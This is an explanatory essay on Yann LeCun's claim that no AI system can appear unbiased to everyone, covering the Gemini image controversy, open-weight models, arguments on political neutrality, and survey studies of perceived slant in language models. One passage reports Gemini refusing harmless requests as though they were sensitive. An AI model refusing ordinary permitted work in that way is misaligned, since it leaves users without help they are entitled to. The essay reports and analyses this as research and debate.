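# Yann LeCun's claim that no AI system can be seen as unbiased by everyone

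## What did LeCun say, and what was he answering?

Yann LeCun, a French computer scientist, argued in March 2024, while he was chief AI scientist at Meta, that nobody can build an unbiased AI system. He was speaking to the interviewer Lex Fridman, and the exchange is in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. A few weeks earlier, Google had switched off part of Gemini, an assistant like ChatGPT that answers questions using a language model, because it was producing historically false pictures of people. LeCun thought an unbiased assistant was impossible because people disagree about what bias is. His remedy was for different groups to build a great many assistants on models that anyone can download, much as a democracy has many newspapers.

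Bias means a departure from some standard of accuracy or fairness. Much of the dispute over Gemini came from people judging the same pictures by different standards.

### The Gemini images

Google added image generation to the Gemini app at the start of February 2024. Within three weeks users were posting the results on social media. Michigan Public's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results "offended our users"* (2024) lists Black Founding Fathers, a female pope and a dark-skinned German soldier of the Nazi era among them. Axios' *Google pauses AI image generation after diversity controversies* (2024) reports that some users also complained of getting gay couples when they had asked for straight ones, and that the criticism came particularly from the right.

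*Google apologizes for 'missing the mark' after Gemini generated racially diverse Nazis*, Robertson's report for the technology site The Verge, is the most careful record of what the tool did. Her colleague asked for a German soldier from 1943 and received what looked like a white man, a Black man and an Asian woman. When Robertson asked for a US senator from the 1800s, the results included several people who appeared to be women of colour, although no woman served in the Senate until 1922. The results were erratic, as her request for the Founding Fathers returned almost exclusively white men, and her request for an American president from the 1800s returned no picture at all.

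Robertson separated two complaints that critics had treated as one. An all-white set of German soldiers would make historical sense, so the pictures of 1943 were wrong. But people were also angry about the results for "an American woman", where the tool has to represent a mixed population in a few invented portraits and nobody can look up the correct mix. Leaving the tool alone would not have solved the problem, because image generators learn from captioned pictures and tend to exaggerate the stereotypes in them. Robertson cited a Washington Post investigation from the year before, in which the prompt "a productive person" produced only white and almost only male figures, while "a person at social services" produced what looked like people of colour.

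Google paused the generation of images of people on 22 February (Morris, 2024, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*). The next day, a senior vice president attributed the failure to two faults (Raghavan, 2024, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*). Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users live all over the world, but the tuning did not account for requests for which a range was plainly wrong. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended, and refused some harmless requests as though they were sensitive. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff the following week that the release had been unacceptable.

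Fridman called the product "Gemini 1.5", the name of one of Google's language models. Raghavan said the pictures came from a feature of the Gemini app that ran on a different model, Imagen 2. The error does not affect the argument that followed, but it obscures the source of the problem. According to Google, the false pictures came from a late adjustment to one product, and the company could change that adjustment.

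### Base models, fine-tuning and open weights

LeCun's remedy depends on how developers make an assistant. He told the UN Security Council at its *9821st meeting* (2024) that they first train a foundation model, then fine-tune it for a particular use. The foundation model, also called a base model, is large and expensive. A base language model learns by predicting the next word in an enormous quantity of text. It assigns a probability to every word that might come next, so whatever is common in the text, including prejudices, becomes likely in the output.

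Fine-tuning is further, cheaper training that changes how an existing model behaves. LeCun described one version of it to Fridman. People rate several answers to the same question, then developers train a small second network to predict those ratings and adjust the model to produce answers with high predicted ratings. He did not connect this method with bias, but the two are closely connected because the method moves the model's answers towards whatever the raters prefer.

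An open-weight model is one whose weights (the numbers set during training) anyone can download, run and fine-tune. LeCun usually calls such models "open source". His main example in 2024 was Llama, Meta's family of language models. When TIME interviewed him that January, it pointed out that Google and Microsoft did not release the weights of their most powerful systems.

### The argument about bias

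The first Gemini failure to catch LeCun's attention was its refusal to produce an image of a man in Tiananmen Square in 1989. VentureBeat reported in February that he had used the refusal as evidence for Meta's policy of releasing its models. In March, Fridman raised that case along with a Black George Washington, and asked him to explain why open source was the answer.

LeCun started from the training data, which reflects the biases of the society that produced it. Some people find the results offensive, and when developers try to correct them, some of the corrections offend other people, for instance by falsifying history. He said "absolutely not" to the question of whether anyone could produce a system with no bias at all. He acknowledged that there are technical difficulties, but his reason was instead that "bias is in the eye of the beholder". People have different ideas of what counts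 as bias, he argued, so no amount of engineering will satisfy them all.

LeCun stated the conclusion in two forms. He first said "you cannot have an unbiased system". About twelve minutes later, presenting it as the same point, he said "you cannot have a system that is perceived as unbiased by everyone". The second version means that any system a company might build will seem biased to somebody. The first is much stronger, because it implies that every system really does depart from the proper standard. The two are equivalent only if a system is biased whenever somebody thinks it is. Otherwise a critic can be mistaken. For example, someone who objected to an all-white picture of German soldiers in 1943 would see bias in it, but there would be none by the standard of historical accuracy.

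LeCun did not point out the shift, and it is easy to miss. *LLM-pilled*, French Tech Journal's report on a talk he gave in 2026, includes only the stronger version, that every model carries implicit bias, as every newspaper does.

His concessions support the weaker reading of his claim. He told Fridman that some facts are indisputable, and that the disagreement concerns opinions and things that people can express in different ways. He also said that a company that pushes its system too far in one direction will make it non-factual, and he gave the Black Nazi soldiers as his example. Both remarks imply that accuracy does not depend on who is judging. That makes the 1943 soldiers, the most famous Gemini picture, a poor illustration of his thesis and the portraits of "an American woman" a much better one, because Google could correct the soldiers without settling any dispute about values.

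LeCun thought people would agree on only a relatively small number of basic principles. Much of the remaining disagreement, in his view, is about politics, morals, religion and culture. Beyond the agreed principles, he said, a useful system will inevitably offend somebody. The word "useful" matters because an assistant could try to avoid giving offence by declining every contested request. Gemini's refusals are some evidence that this wouldn't work, since they also angered people, including LeCun.

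Fridman had a different explanation for Gemini. He suggested that most people in the technology industry lean left and that their politics had shown through when they tried to remove bias. LeCun disagreed and thought the cause was the customers' politics. A big company has to avoid offending too many people, so it makes its product "safe, whatever that means", and it can easily overdo this. When Fridman read out the investor Marc Andreessen's list of pressures on large technology firms, LeCun agreed that congressional investigations and legal liability frighten them.

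Google's explanation fits LeCun's account fairly well, since Raghavan justified the tuning by the variety of people who use the product. But it can't rule out Fridman's account, because a company has little reason to blame its own staff's politics in a public apology. If the engineers' views were the cause, a firm with different engineers might avoid the problem, but if the cause is fear of losing customers, every company that sells one assistant to a mass public, including Meta, will have it.

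### From bias to open models

LeCun's case for having many AI systems also depends on a prediction about how people will get information. It isn't enough that no system will satisfy everyone, since people put up with plenty of imperfect things that come in a single version. He said people will soon do nearly everything digital through AI assistants, which will replace search engines and be built into smart glasses that can translate a menu or describe a monument. If a handful of companies on the west coast of the United States supply all the assistants, those companies will control what he called the repository of all human knowledge.

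He compared this with the press, saying that people in democracies want it to be free and diverse because they do not want all their information to come from one source. He also said that science makes progress because people argue for different opinions. The comparison with the press explains why he accepted that each assistant would look biased to someone. People don't expect a newspaper to look neutral to every reader, and readers who distrust one can buy another.

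Training a good base model costs so much that only a few companies can do it, so LeCun could not simply call for more base models. He proposed that some of the best ones should be open, and that citizens' groups, governments, charities and companies should fine-tune them on their own data for their own purposes. The expensive training would then happen only a few times, while the cheaper fine-tuning could be repeated thousands of times. When Fridman concluded that open source was better, LeCun clarified that his goal was diversity, which open source made possible.

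His examples were mostly about language and access. A founder of the Indian company Infosys was funding efforts to make Llama 2 work in all 22 of India's official languages. A former colleague, Moustapha Cisse, wanted models in the local languages of Senegal so that people with little access to doctors could get medical information. LeCun also said the French government would not accept three American companies controlling its citizens' digital diet. Only the French example is close to the dispute over Gemini. The other two would be good reasons for open models even if everyone agreed about what bias was.

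LeCun wanted variety within limits. When Fridman wondered whether left-wing and right-wing models might divide people further, LeCun replied that there have to be some guardrails (limits on what a system will produce, meant to prevent harm), just as there are limits to free speech. He imagined a minimum set that everybody would accept, with each community adding its own on top. He hoped this would be possible with a future type of AI system, in which developers could write the limits into the objective the system pursues. This assumes that people can agree on the minimum, though he had said a few minutes before that they agree on rather little.

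### LeCun's position and his later statements

LeCun had a stake in the debate in 2024, because the openness he recommended for democracy was also his employer's strategy. He was Meta's chief AI scientist from 2018 to 2025, after founding and directing its research laboratory, and is also a professor at New York University, according to his speaker biography at ECCV (2026), a computer vision conference. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the leading prize in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on deep learning, according to *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026). French Tech Journal reports that he argued vehemently within Meta for making Llama 2 open before Mark Zuckerberg decided to do it. He told Fridman that Meta lost no revenue by giving the model away, since it already had the users and could buy any useful application that outsiders built.

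LeCun was already making this case for open models before Google launched Gemini's image feature. When TIME interviewed him on 26 January 2024, he drew the same comparison to the press and argued from the world's variety of languages, cultures and values, and from the danger of depending on a closed system. He did not say that unbiased systems are impossible, either in that interview or to the UN Security Council that December, when he again asked for assistants that were "numerous and diverse" and reported that developers had published 85,000 models derived from Llama. He can therefore make the case for open models with or without the claim about bias.

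He has since left Meta and is executive chairman of AMI Labs, a company he founded to build AI that can deal with the physical world. He still held this view when he gave a keynote at the UN's headquarters in New York on 23 June 2026, a date given by Richardson (2026) in *UN Open Source Week 2026 Part 1*. In the UN's automatic transcript, he says, "There is no such thing as an unbiased AI system", which is the stronger form of the claim. He then repeated his argument about assistants and the press, but now named both China and the American west coast as places where too few companies hold too much control.

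He said much the same that month at VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris. Maddyness quotes him asking for "a wide diversity of AI assistants", which people would build on an open foundation model to suit their own language, culture, values and political views. The week before, the US government had ordered the American company Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to its two most powerful models, which gave his audience a fresh reason to listen. The order is relevant to the danger of relying on a few suppliers, but not to whether their models are biased.

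The main change since 2024 is who might provide the open base model. In 2024, LeCun could point to his own employer, Meta. By the time of the Paris talk, French Tech Journal wrote, Meta had "clammed up" and Chinese laboratories led in open models, and LeCun was putting his hopes in Project Tapestry, an effort to train a shared open model across many countries.

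## Is it true that every AI system will look biased to someone?

Every AI system will almost certainly look biased to someone, if only because the popular ones have so many users that somebody will object to whatever they say on a contested question. This is the weakest of three claims that a listener could take from LeCun's remark. A stronger one is that when two large groups disagree, as Democrats and Republicans do, no answer is acceptable to both. The strongest is that no standard exists by which one system is less biased than another, in which case a company would have no way to make its system less biased.

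LeCun's argument requires more than a few dissenters. His remark that each correction offends other people is a prediction about large groups, and it could be false even if no assistant ever pleases everyone.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose an assistant's possible answers to a question about gun control lie on a scale from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right). People on the left accept anything from −6 to +2, and people on the right accept anything from −1 to +7. Both groups accept any answer between −1 and +2, although neither may think it ideal. A company whose assistant answers at −5 could move the answer to 0, which people on the right would accept and people on the left would still accept.

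Now suppose that the left accepts only answers from −8 to −3 and the right only those from +1 to +6. No answer is acceptable to both. Moving the assistant from −5 to +3 replaces critics on the right with critics on the left, as LeCun predicted, and moving it to −1 satisfies neither side. But some answers are still less biased than others, if we measure bias by distance from what each group accepts. An answer at −1 is two points from the left's range and two from the right's. An answer at +10 is more biased because it is farther from both, at 13 points from the left's range and four from the right's.

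Finally, if one very strict person who accepts nothing below +9 joins the two groups with overlapping ranges, no answer is acceptable to everyone, though an answer at 0 still satisfies everyone else. A popular assistant is nearly certain to have such a user. If each of 10,000 people had a one-in-a-thousand chance of rejecting an answer, independently of the others, the chance that nobody rejected it would be 0.999 to the power of 10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. So a developer can infer almost nothing from somebody's objection about whether the two large groups' ranges overlap.

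The scale covers only matters of opinion. Gemini's soldiers of 1943 would have been false even if every user had liked them.

### The philosophical case against neutrality

Political neutrality means not favouring some political viewpoints over others. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that no system can fully achieve it. They argue that a moderate answer is still a political position, and that saying nothing favours whichever side is already stronger. Even the wish to be neutral rests on values such as tolerance and civility, which not everybody puts first. They also give technical reasons, for which they cite LeCun among others. Training data and raters have biases, and because a model's answers vary by chance, it could be neutral on average and still lean in a particular answer.

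The philosophical part of this argument comes from an older debate about whether a state can be neutral between its citizens' ideas of a good life. *Embracing Contradiction* (Dai and Xiao, 2025) summarises the American philosopher John Rawls's view that neutrality of effect is impossible. Institutions such as schools will make some ways of life more popular than others, whatever anyone intends. The same is surely true of an assistant with millions of readers. Its answers on gun control will change some minds, and those changes are very unlikely to cancel out.

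Neutrality of effect is only one standard, though, and a very demanding one. Alan Patten, in *Liberal Neutrality* (2012), agrees that almost no policy is neutral in its effects and proposes judging how a policy treats people instead. He imagines a local authority that opens a field to any group wanting to play a team sport. Many residents want to play softball, but too few want to play cricket for a proper game. Softball gains far more from the policy, but the authority has treated the two sports equally because it has given their players the same right to the field.

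Patten also replies to the point about tolerance and civility. A country might stay neutral in a quarrel between Denmark and Norway because it wants to remain friends with Sweden. Its conduct in the quarrel is neutral even though its motive is not. Patten was writing about states, and equal treatment is harder to define for an assistant than for a playing field. But without forecasting the effect on readers, a developer can at least check whether an assistant argues equally well for both sides.

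Fisher and colleagues don't conclude that developers should give up. They rely on the philosopher Joseph Raz's remark that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". However, Iwasa (2010), in *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality*, reads Raz as arguing that a state can neither achieve neutrality nor even approximate it. The two positions are compatible, because one state can be more neutral than another even if neither comes close to neutrality. Raz's remark therefore supports only the modest claim that AI systems can differ in how far they fall short of complete neutrality. Only evidence can show whether developers are able to narrow the gap.

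Dai and Xiao compare this with a well-known result about fairness in statistics. Imagine a bank that flags borrowers it expects to default. Let p be the share of a group who will default, PPV the share of flagged borrowers who really do, FNR the share of defaulters the bank misses, and FPR the share of reliable borrowers it wrongly flags. These are linked by a formula:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

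Suppose a bank flags borrowers it expects to default. In each of two groups, 80% of the borrowers it flags do default, and it misses 20% of those who default. If half of one group defaults but only 40% of the other, the bank must wrongly flag 20% of the reliable borrowers in the first group and about 13% in the second. It cannot make all three rates equal across the groups unless the groups default at the same rate or its predictions are perfect. Yet Dai and Xiao report that when Bell and colleagues allowed small differences, they found plenty of models that came close on all the measures, in tests on 18 real datasets. Political neutrality has no such formula, so this is only an analogy, but it shows that a goal can be quite easy to approach even when it is impossible to reach exactly.

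### Opposed viewers of the same news

The best evidence for LeCun's prediction comes from a 1985 study of television news, *The Hostile Media Phenomenon*. Vallone, Ross and Lepper showed 144 Stanford students the same 36 minutes of American news coverage of the 1982 massacre of civilians in two Beirut refugee camps and Israel's responsibility for it. Sixty-eight students were generally pro-Israeli, 27 were pro-Arab and 49 had mixed or neutral feelings. They rated the coverage from 1 (strongly biased against Israel) to 9 (strongly biased in its favour), with 5 as fair.

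| Average answer | Pro-Israeli | Neutral | Pro-Arab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of the coverage (5 = fair) | 2.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 |
| References to Israel that were favourable | 16% | 19% | 42% |
| References to Israel that were unfavourable | 57% | 54% | 26% |
| Neutral viewers who would turn against Israel | 68% | 65% | 37% |

Each side thought the news favoured the other. They even disagreed about what they had watched, giving very different counts of favourable and unfavourable references. When Vallone and colleagues adjusted for the difference in counts, the two sides still disagreed about how fair the coverage was. The researchers suggested that someone who thinks the truth lies almost entirely on one side will find a balanced report unfair. Students who considered themselves well informed saw more bias against their side, so more information probably would not have reconciled the two sides.

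These students resemble the two groups in the example whose ranges do not meet. But Vallone and colleagues chose a bitter dispute, and recruited partly from pro-Arab and pro-Israeli student associations, because their earlier attempts with milder partisans had disappointed them. Three days before the 1980 presidential election, they had telephoned 160 registered voters, and 66% said the media had been fair. Nearly all of those who saw bias thought it was against their own candidate. When the researchers showed particular articles to supporters of Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan, they found no general tendency to see hostile bias. Few of these people had strong feelings about either man.

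Later research has mostly confirmed the effect. *Visual Attention and Hostile Media Perception in TikTok War News* cites a meta-analysis of 34 studies that found a moderate effect, which was larger among people more involved in the issue. *Hostile media perception affects news bias, but not news sharing intentions* (Lo Iacono and Dores Cruz, 2022) reports two experiments, with about 800 participants each, in which American partisans saw neutral coverage as biased when it came from an outlet on the other side. People could distrust an AI assistant's maker in the same way, and rewording the assistant's answers would not change that.

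### How Americans judge assistants

If people reacted to assistants as those students reacted to the news, Republicans would see them as slanted left and Democrats would see them as slanted right. The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall tested this in 2025 by measuring perceived slant, the political lean people report seeing in an answer. They asked 24 language models from eight companies questions on 30 political topics. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, 10,007 Americans then made 180,126 judgments, comparing pairs of answers without knowing which model had written them.

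Republicans and Democrats largely agreed on which way the models leaned. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that on 18 of the 30 questions, both groups saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a stronger slant than Democrats did, and they saw one in models from all eight companies, while Democrats saw one in models from seven.

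Perceived slant also differed between companies. On average, respondents' ratings of Google's models and those of the Chinese company DeepSeek were statistically indistinguishable from neutral. OpenAI's models had the highest perceived slant, four times that of Google's, and the models of xAI, Elon Musk's company, had the second highest. Republicans still saw some slant in Google's answers, despite the neutral average. But members of both parties, judging answers without a company's name on them, put so many of the systems on the same side of neutral that it is hard to argue that nobody can rank them.

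The researchers also told the models to take a neutral stance. In an example Harrison gives, one of Alibaba's models had said the death penalty should be abolished because execution allows no second chance, and respondents saw this as left-leaning. Under the neutrality prompt, a Google model gave strong arguments for each side and said there was no widespread consensus. Respondents saw less slant in neutral answers like this, thought them better, trusted them more and were more willing to use the model. Polarization Research Lab says perceived slant fell most among Republicans.

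In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall describes a rerun on models released by late summer 2025. Respondents saw a noticeable left slant in all the major models except Gemini, and saw the most in xAI's Grok. Republicans again saw more of it than Democrats, but Democrats saw it in three of the five models. Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave higher quality ratings to answers that respondents had scored as unslanted. Hall, who discloses that he is paid to advise Meta on unrelated matters, writes, in LeCun's phrase, that political bias is "in the eye of the beholder", but adds that the beholders agree more than one might expect.

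These results count against LeCun's prediction, at least for American parties and the models of 2025. If correcting a slant only changed who objected, the neutrality prompt should have lost a model about as much goodwill among Democrats as it gained among Republicans. Instead, it seems that models could move towards the right before many Democrats minded, as in the example with overlapping ranges. The results don't test the claim that somebody will always object, since an average can improve while some people remain furious.

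### Balanced answers from newer models

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, repeated the exercise on newer models with a different standard. They asked 7,434 Americans for their own positions on issues such as abortion and immigration, then had them rate answers to questions taken from Reddit. Participants rated their agreement with the statement "I approve of this AI response" on a scale from 0 ("strongly disagree") to 1 ("strongly agree"), so 0.75 means "agree".

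One definition of a neutral answer has two steps. The first step removes any answer if another would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. The second selects, from the answers that remain, the one with the smallest gap in approval between the two sides. This definition is consistent with LeCun's premise that bias depends on who is judging, because its only standard is people's approval, but it still allows anyone to rank answers.

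The table gives average approval over all 20 issues. GPT 5.4 wrote the three answers in the bottom rows after being told either to argue one side or to give each side a short paragraph.

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
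| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Replacing the liberal answer with the conservative one almost exactly reverses who is unhappy, as LeCun said it would, but using the balanced answer does not. The balanced answer scored 0.08 higher than GPT's default among conservatives and 0.03 lower among liberals. On every issue, at least one answer scored above 0.60 with both sides. However, these scores are averages that reflect fairly mild approval, and a score of 0.60 does not mean that 60% of people approved.

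Grok's default had almost no lean, but that was because the two sides were equally unenthusiastic about it. Conservatives liked it no more than GPT's default, and liberals liked it much less than any rival's default. On 19 of the 20 issues, one side would have liked some other answer more, and the other side would have liked it at least as much.

Stray and colleagues also found someone like the strict person in the example, a participant who rejected a balanced answer on school vouchers because "there are not two sides of this coin". Across all the issues, participants gave very low ratings to 4% of balanced answers, 7% of default answers and 14% of one-sided answers. Every kind of answer drew some objections, but developers have considerable control over how many people object, though less on some issues than on others. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced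 answer than for one that took their side. Stray and colleagues attribute such large drops to people disliking any inclusion of the other side.

It is less clear that people prefer neutral answers to ones that agree with them. Hall's respondents rated unslanted answers higher, whereas Stray and colleagues' respondents approved slightly more of answers that argued their own side. Part of the difference may come from the questions asked. Stray and colleagues found that ratings of approval, fairness and bias rise and fall together, so people may call an answer unslanted because they like it. People may also favour their own side when choosing an assistant. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) reports that 88.8% of liberals chose a left-leaning bot and 64.2% of conservatives a right-leaning one. These shares alone don't show how many would have passed over a good balanced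 bot.

### What the surveys leave open

How much slant researchers find depends on how they test for it. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave 26 models three political questionnaires. On one of them, the Political Compass, nearly all the models scored as libertarian left. But its "social" scale had almost no correlation with another questionnaire's measure of attitudes to authority, though the two are supposed to be similar. The instructions matter too. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, retested a Washington Post audit that had limited ChatGPT to 30 words, which leaves little room to present two sides. Without the limit, the share of answers giving only left-leaning arguments fell to 62%, and without any of the audit's special instructions it fell to 34%.

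Perceived slant is also a poor guide to accuracy. Hall recalls that in February 2024 somebody asked Gemini whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had done more harm to society, and it replied that this was for each person to decide. That answer is absurd, even though it takes no side. The surveys by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall and by Stray and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by asking about policies on which people's values differ. Hall told Harrison that on factual questions, stating the facts might strike people as biased.

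Both surveys hid the name of the model, so distrust of its maker couldn't affect the results. Both also recruited only Americans, while LeCun was talking about the whole world. An answer that Democrats and Republicans both accept could still be unacceptable to many people in India or Senegal, and it may not be available in their languages. Stray and colleagues designed their measure to work with any country's disputes and hope that others will try it outside the United States.

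## Do open models give people assistants that really differ?

Open models already give people assistants that differ in language and in what they will discuss. The evidence that they differ much in values is weaker, and one of the discouraging results comes from a project that LeCun advises.

LeCun's remedy could fail even if he is right about bias. If many assistants built on open models all had much the same outlook, someone who distrusted one would have little reason to switch to another.

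### How a group makes its own assistant

A group can continue an open-weight model's original training with text it chooses, such as laws or religious writing. It can also write sample answers for the model to imitate, or have its own members rate the model's answers in place of the developer's raters. The cheapest method, which requires no training, is to write a standing instruction that the model receives before every conversation, such as one telling it to reply in Wolof. This method also works with many closed models.

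These methods can change an assistant's language, its tone, the opinions it states and the requests it refuses. They are worse at adding knowledge that the base model lacks. LeCun said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that a language model typically learns from about ten trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A group with a few million tokens of its own can't replace much of that, so its assistant will probably keep most of the base model's knowledge and many of its gaps.

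Refusals are easier to change. DeepSeek's Chinese model R1 avoided subjects censored in China. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released a retrained version, R1 1776, and reported that it answered questions about those subjects and was about as good as the original at mathematics and reasoning. This is close to what LeCun wanted after Gemini refused to produce an image of the man in Tiananmen Square. Outsiders changed what R1 would discuss without its maker's help, which nobody outside Google could do with Gemini.

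### Indian and other national models

One of LeCun's examples in 2024 was a project to adapt Llama 2 to India's languages. Several of the most prominent models India has since gained for those languages are not versions of Llama. BharatGen, a publicly funded project led from the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, covers all 22 official languages, according to Free Press Journal's *IIT Bombay Takes Homegrown AI BharatGen To The World Stage*. Its developers trained one of its models from scratch in English and Hindi, according to BharatGen's *Param-1-Instruct*. Faisal (2026) reports in *India Unveils Chariot-1, Its First Homegrown Foundation Models for 11 Languages* that the startup Chariot also built its models from scratch, for English and ten Indian languages.

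LeCun had told Fridman, "You can't have any of this unless you have open source platforms." That was too strong, at least for a country with India's resources. But the Indian models are fairly small. Param-1 has 2.9 billion parameters, or weights, and Chariot's largest has about 11 billion, while the largest Llama 2 had 70 billion. The early version of Param-1 had only 19 downloads on the government's listing, and its licence forbids commercial use.

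The Indian company Sarvam's approach is closer to LeCun's plan. ANI's *Sarvam AI Launches Platform for India-Centric AI Models* (2026) describes a service that gives other organisations base models of 7 billion and 70 billion parameters, with data and tools for fine-tuning them. The main difference from LeCun's plan is that the base models are Indian.

Other countries have made similar efforts. The AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report* describes a meeting in Paris in May 2026, which LeCun opened, where developers presented Switzerland's Apertus and the United Arab Emirates' K2 alongside BharatGen. The Swiss team emphasised using data responsibly and covering many languages. K2's developers wanted a model's behaviour to be traceable to its training data, so that a government could later audit a particular source or remove its influence. These are good reasons for a country to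 want its own model, but they have little to do with whether its citizens will find the answers less biased.

### How similar are the models' values?

Having more models doesn't guarantee a wider range of values. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) compared people's preferences with the answers of 21 models, some open and some commercial. Most of the researchers worked at Meta, several in the laboratory LeCun founded.

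They surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India about everyday requests, such as help with writing or travel plans. For each request, participants chose among four answers. Two represented opposite values, one was balanced, and one was a Llama model's usual answer. The main analysis used two scales, one running from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from valuing economic and physical security to valuing self-expression.

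People's choices varied widely within every country, but the models' answers in English were almost all secular and self-expressive. They matched only 41% of people's preferences. The other 59% fell below the lowest-scoring model on at least one of the two scales. The models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less strongly, and some gave more traditional answers in Hindi.

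A second study, *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), looked at similarity more generally. The researchers gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. They converted every answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured how closely the lists matched. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for randomly paired answers. A DeepSeek model and an OpenAI model used some of the same phrases to advertise iPhone cases.

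These figures are less striking than they look. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) points out that any two answers to the same request share a subject and usually a format. Even when such answers expressed different ideas, their typical similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of the pairs scored above 0.8, a level that Jiang and colleagues had treated as a sign of repetition. Pairs in Jiang and colleagues' study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains. But nobody gave the same requests to a comparable group of people, who might also have repeated one another.

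Schaeffer and colleagues did find repetition in their own test. They asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, and 80.5% of the 750 answers compared time to a river. They also found that changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied.

The Meta study is better evidence about LeCun's remedy because it concerns values and compares the models with people. It shows that models from many companies, including some that release their weights, can have similar values by default. This fits the American surveys in which respondents saw a left-leaning slant in models from nearly every company. But these studies tested general-purpose models, whereas LeCun was counting on communities to fine-tune their own.

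Zhang and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuning could give a model values it didn't usually express. Some people who tell an assistant they are struggling with a loss would want a reply that draws on their faith, while others would prefer a secular one. If raters see only secular replies, those who wanted a religious one can't show it, and the model can't learn that preference from them.

This is roughly what happened when the researchers used answers collected in the normal way. Four methods of adapting a model had little success, even when the answers came from 21 different models. The researchers then asked one model to write four answers at once that represented diverse values. The share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with at least one that emphasised security rose from 30% to 53%. All four methods worked much better with these answers.

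This is encouraging for LeCun because it suggests that a model can express many more values than it usually does. But a community has to look for those values deliberately. If it downloads a model and only rates the answers the model usually gives, it may end up with an assistant much like everyone else's.

### Project Tapestry

Project Tapestry is an attempt to let many countries help train the base model as well as fine-tune it. The AI Alliance, a non-profit coalition of more than 200 organisations, launched it in April 2026 with LeCun as chief science adviser. His reason, given on the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* page, is that "open weights alone do not make pretraining participatory". He adds that most of the world downloads the finished model and almost nobody shapes how it is made. This is a significant addition to his 2024 argument, which relied on fine-tuning for variety.

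Each partner in the project further trains a copy of a shared model on its own computers with its own data, then sends back the changed weights. The organisers combine all the partners' changes into a new shared model and send it out for the next round of training. The partners never share their data, and each can also make a separate version of the model for its own use.

The first trials, which the AI Alliance calls Milestone Zero, ended on 1 September 2026. BharatGen and Monash University in Australia took part, and the four training sites included Sydney and Virginia. The partners trained shared models without moving their data, and a site could continue working when another lost its connection. Halving the number of times the sites combined their weights, with the same total amount of training, made the result about a third worse.

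Unequal computing power was also a problem. The Indian site had more than the Australian one, so it finished processing its data first and merged only a couple of its partner's updates. If the same happened in a larger project, partners with less computing power might have little influence on a model meant to represent them too.

The most important result for LeCun's argument was that further training on culturally specific text changed how a model answered surveys about values, but did not significantly change how it behaved in open-ended use. People are far more likely to ask an assistant what to say to a grieving friend or whether to move away from their parents than to give it a values survey. After such training, an assistant may answer a survey as an Egyptian might but still give the same advice as before.

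*Cultural-CPT validation harness + Egypt/Arabic pilot* (jneums, 2026), by a contributor to the project's public code, describes a test of this kind in more detail. The test used Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and two sets of articles from Arabic Wikipedia. One set covered subjects such as law, religion and the family, and the other covered more neutral subjects, such as weather and mathematics. Both sets were in Arabic, so if the first moved the model's survey answers closer to those of Egyptians than the second did, the content of the articles would probably be the reason.

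The first set had a greater effect, by 0.051 points on average across four samples of articles. But it moved the answers only 0.039 points towards Egypt's position, less than the 0.05 that jneums had required in advance. For comparison, Egypt and Sweden are more than a point apart on each of the survey's two scales. When the test started from the version of Qwen that Alibaba had already fine-tuned as an assistant, the first set no longer had a greater effect.

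The experiment was small, with fewer than a million tokens in each set, and a larger one might show a bigger effect. But in most runs, telling the model to answer as an Egyptian worked at least as well as the extra training. If that remains true on a larger scale, a group could get much of the same variety from a closed model that accepts instructions.

### Many newspapers, or many editions of one?

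Assistants built on the same base model are perhaps most like newspapers that buy most of their reporting from one news agency. Each can write its own editorials and decide what to leave out. But if the agency gets a story wrong or never covers it, all the newspapers are likely to get it wrong or miss it too.

This arrangement addresses one of LeCun's two worries from 2024 better than the other. If people mainly disagree about values, different editorials may be enough, provided that fine-tuning can change them. They would do less about his fear that a few companies would control the repository of all human knowledge, because those companies would still choose what the base model learned. The AI Alliance's Project Tapestry is meant to solve this second problem but hasn't yet. According to its technical website, the project will begin with an existing open-weight model. It plans to train a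 small model from scratch by the end of 2026 and to attempt one that rivals the best models no earlier than the summer of 2027, if it can find the money, data and computing power.

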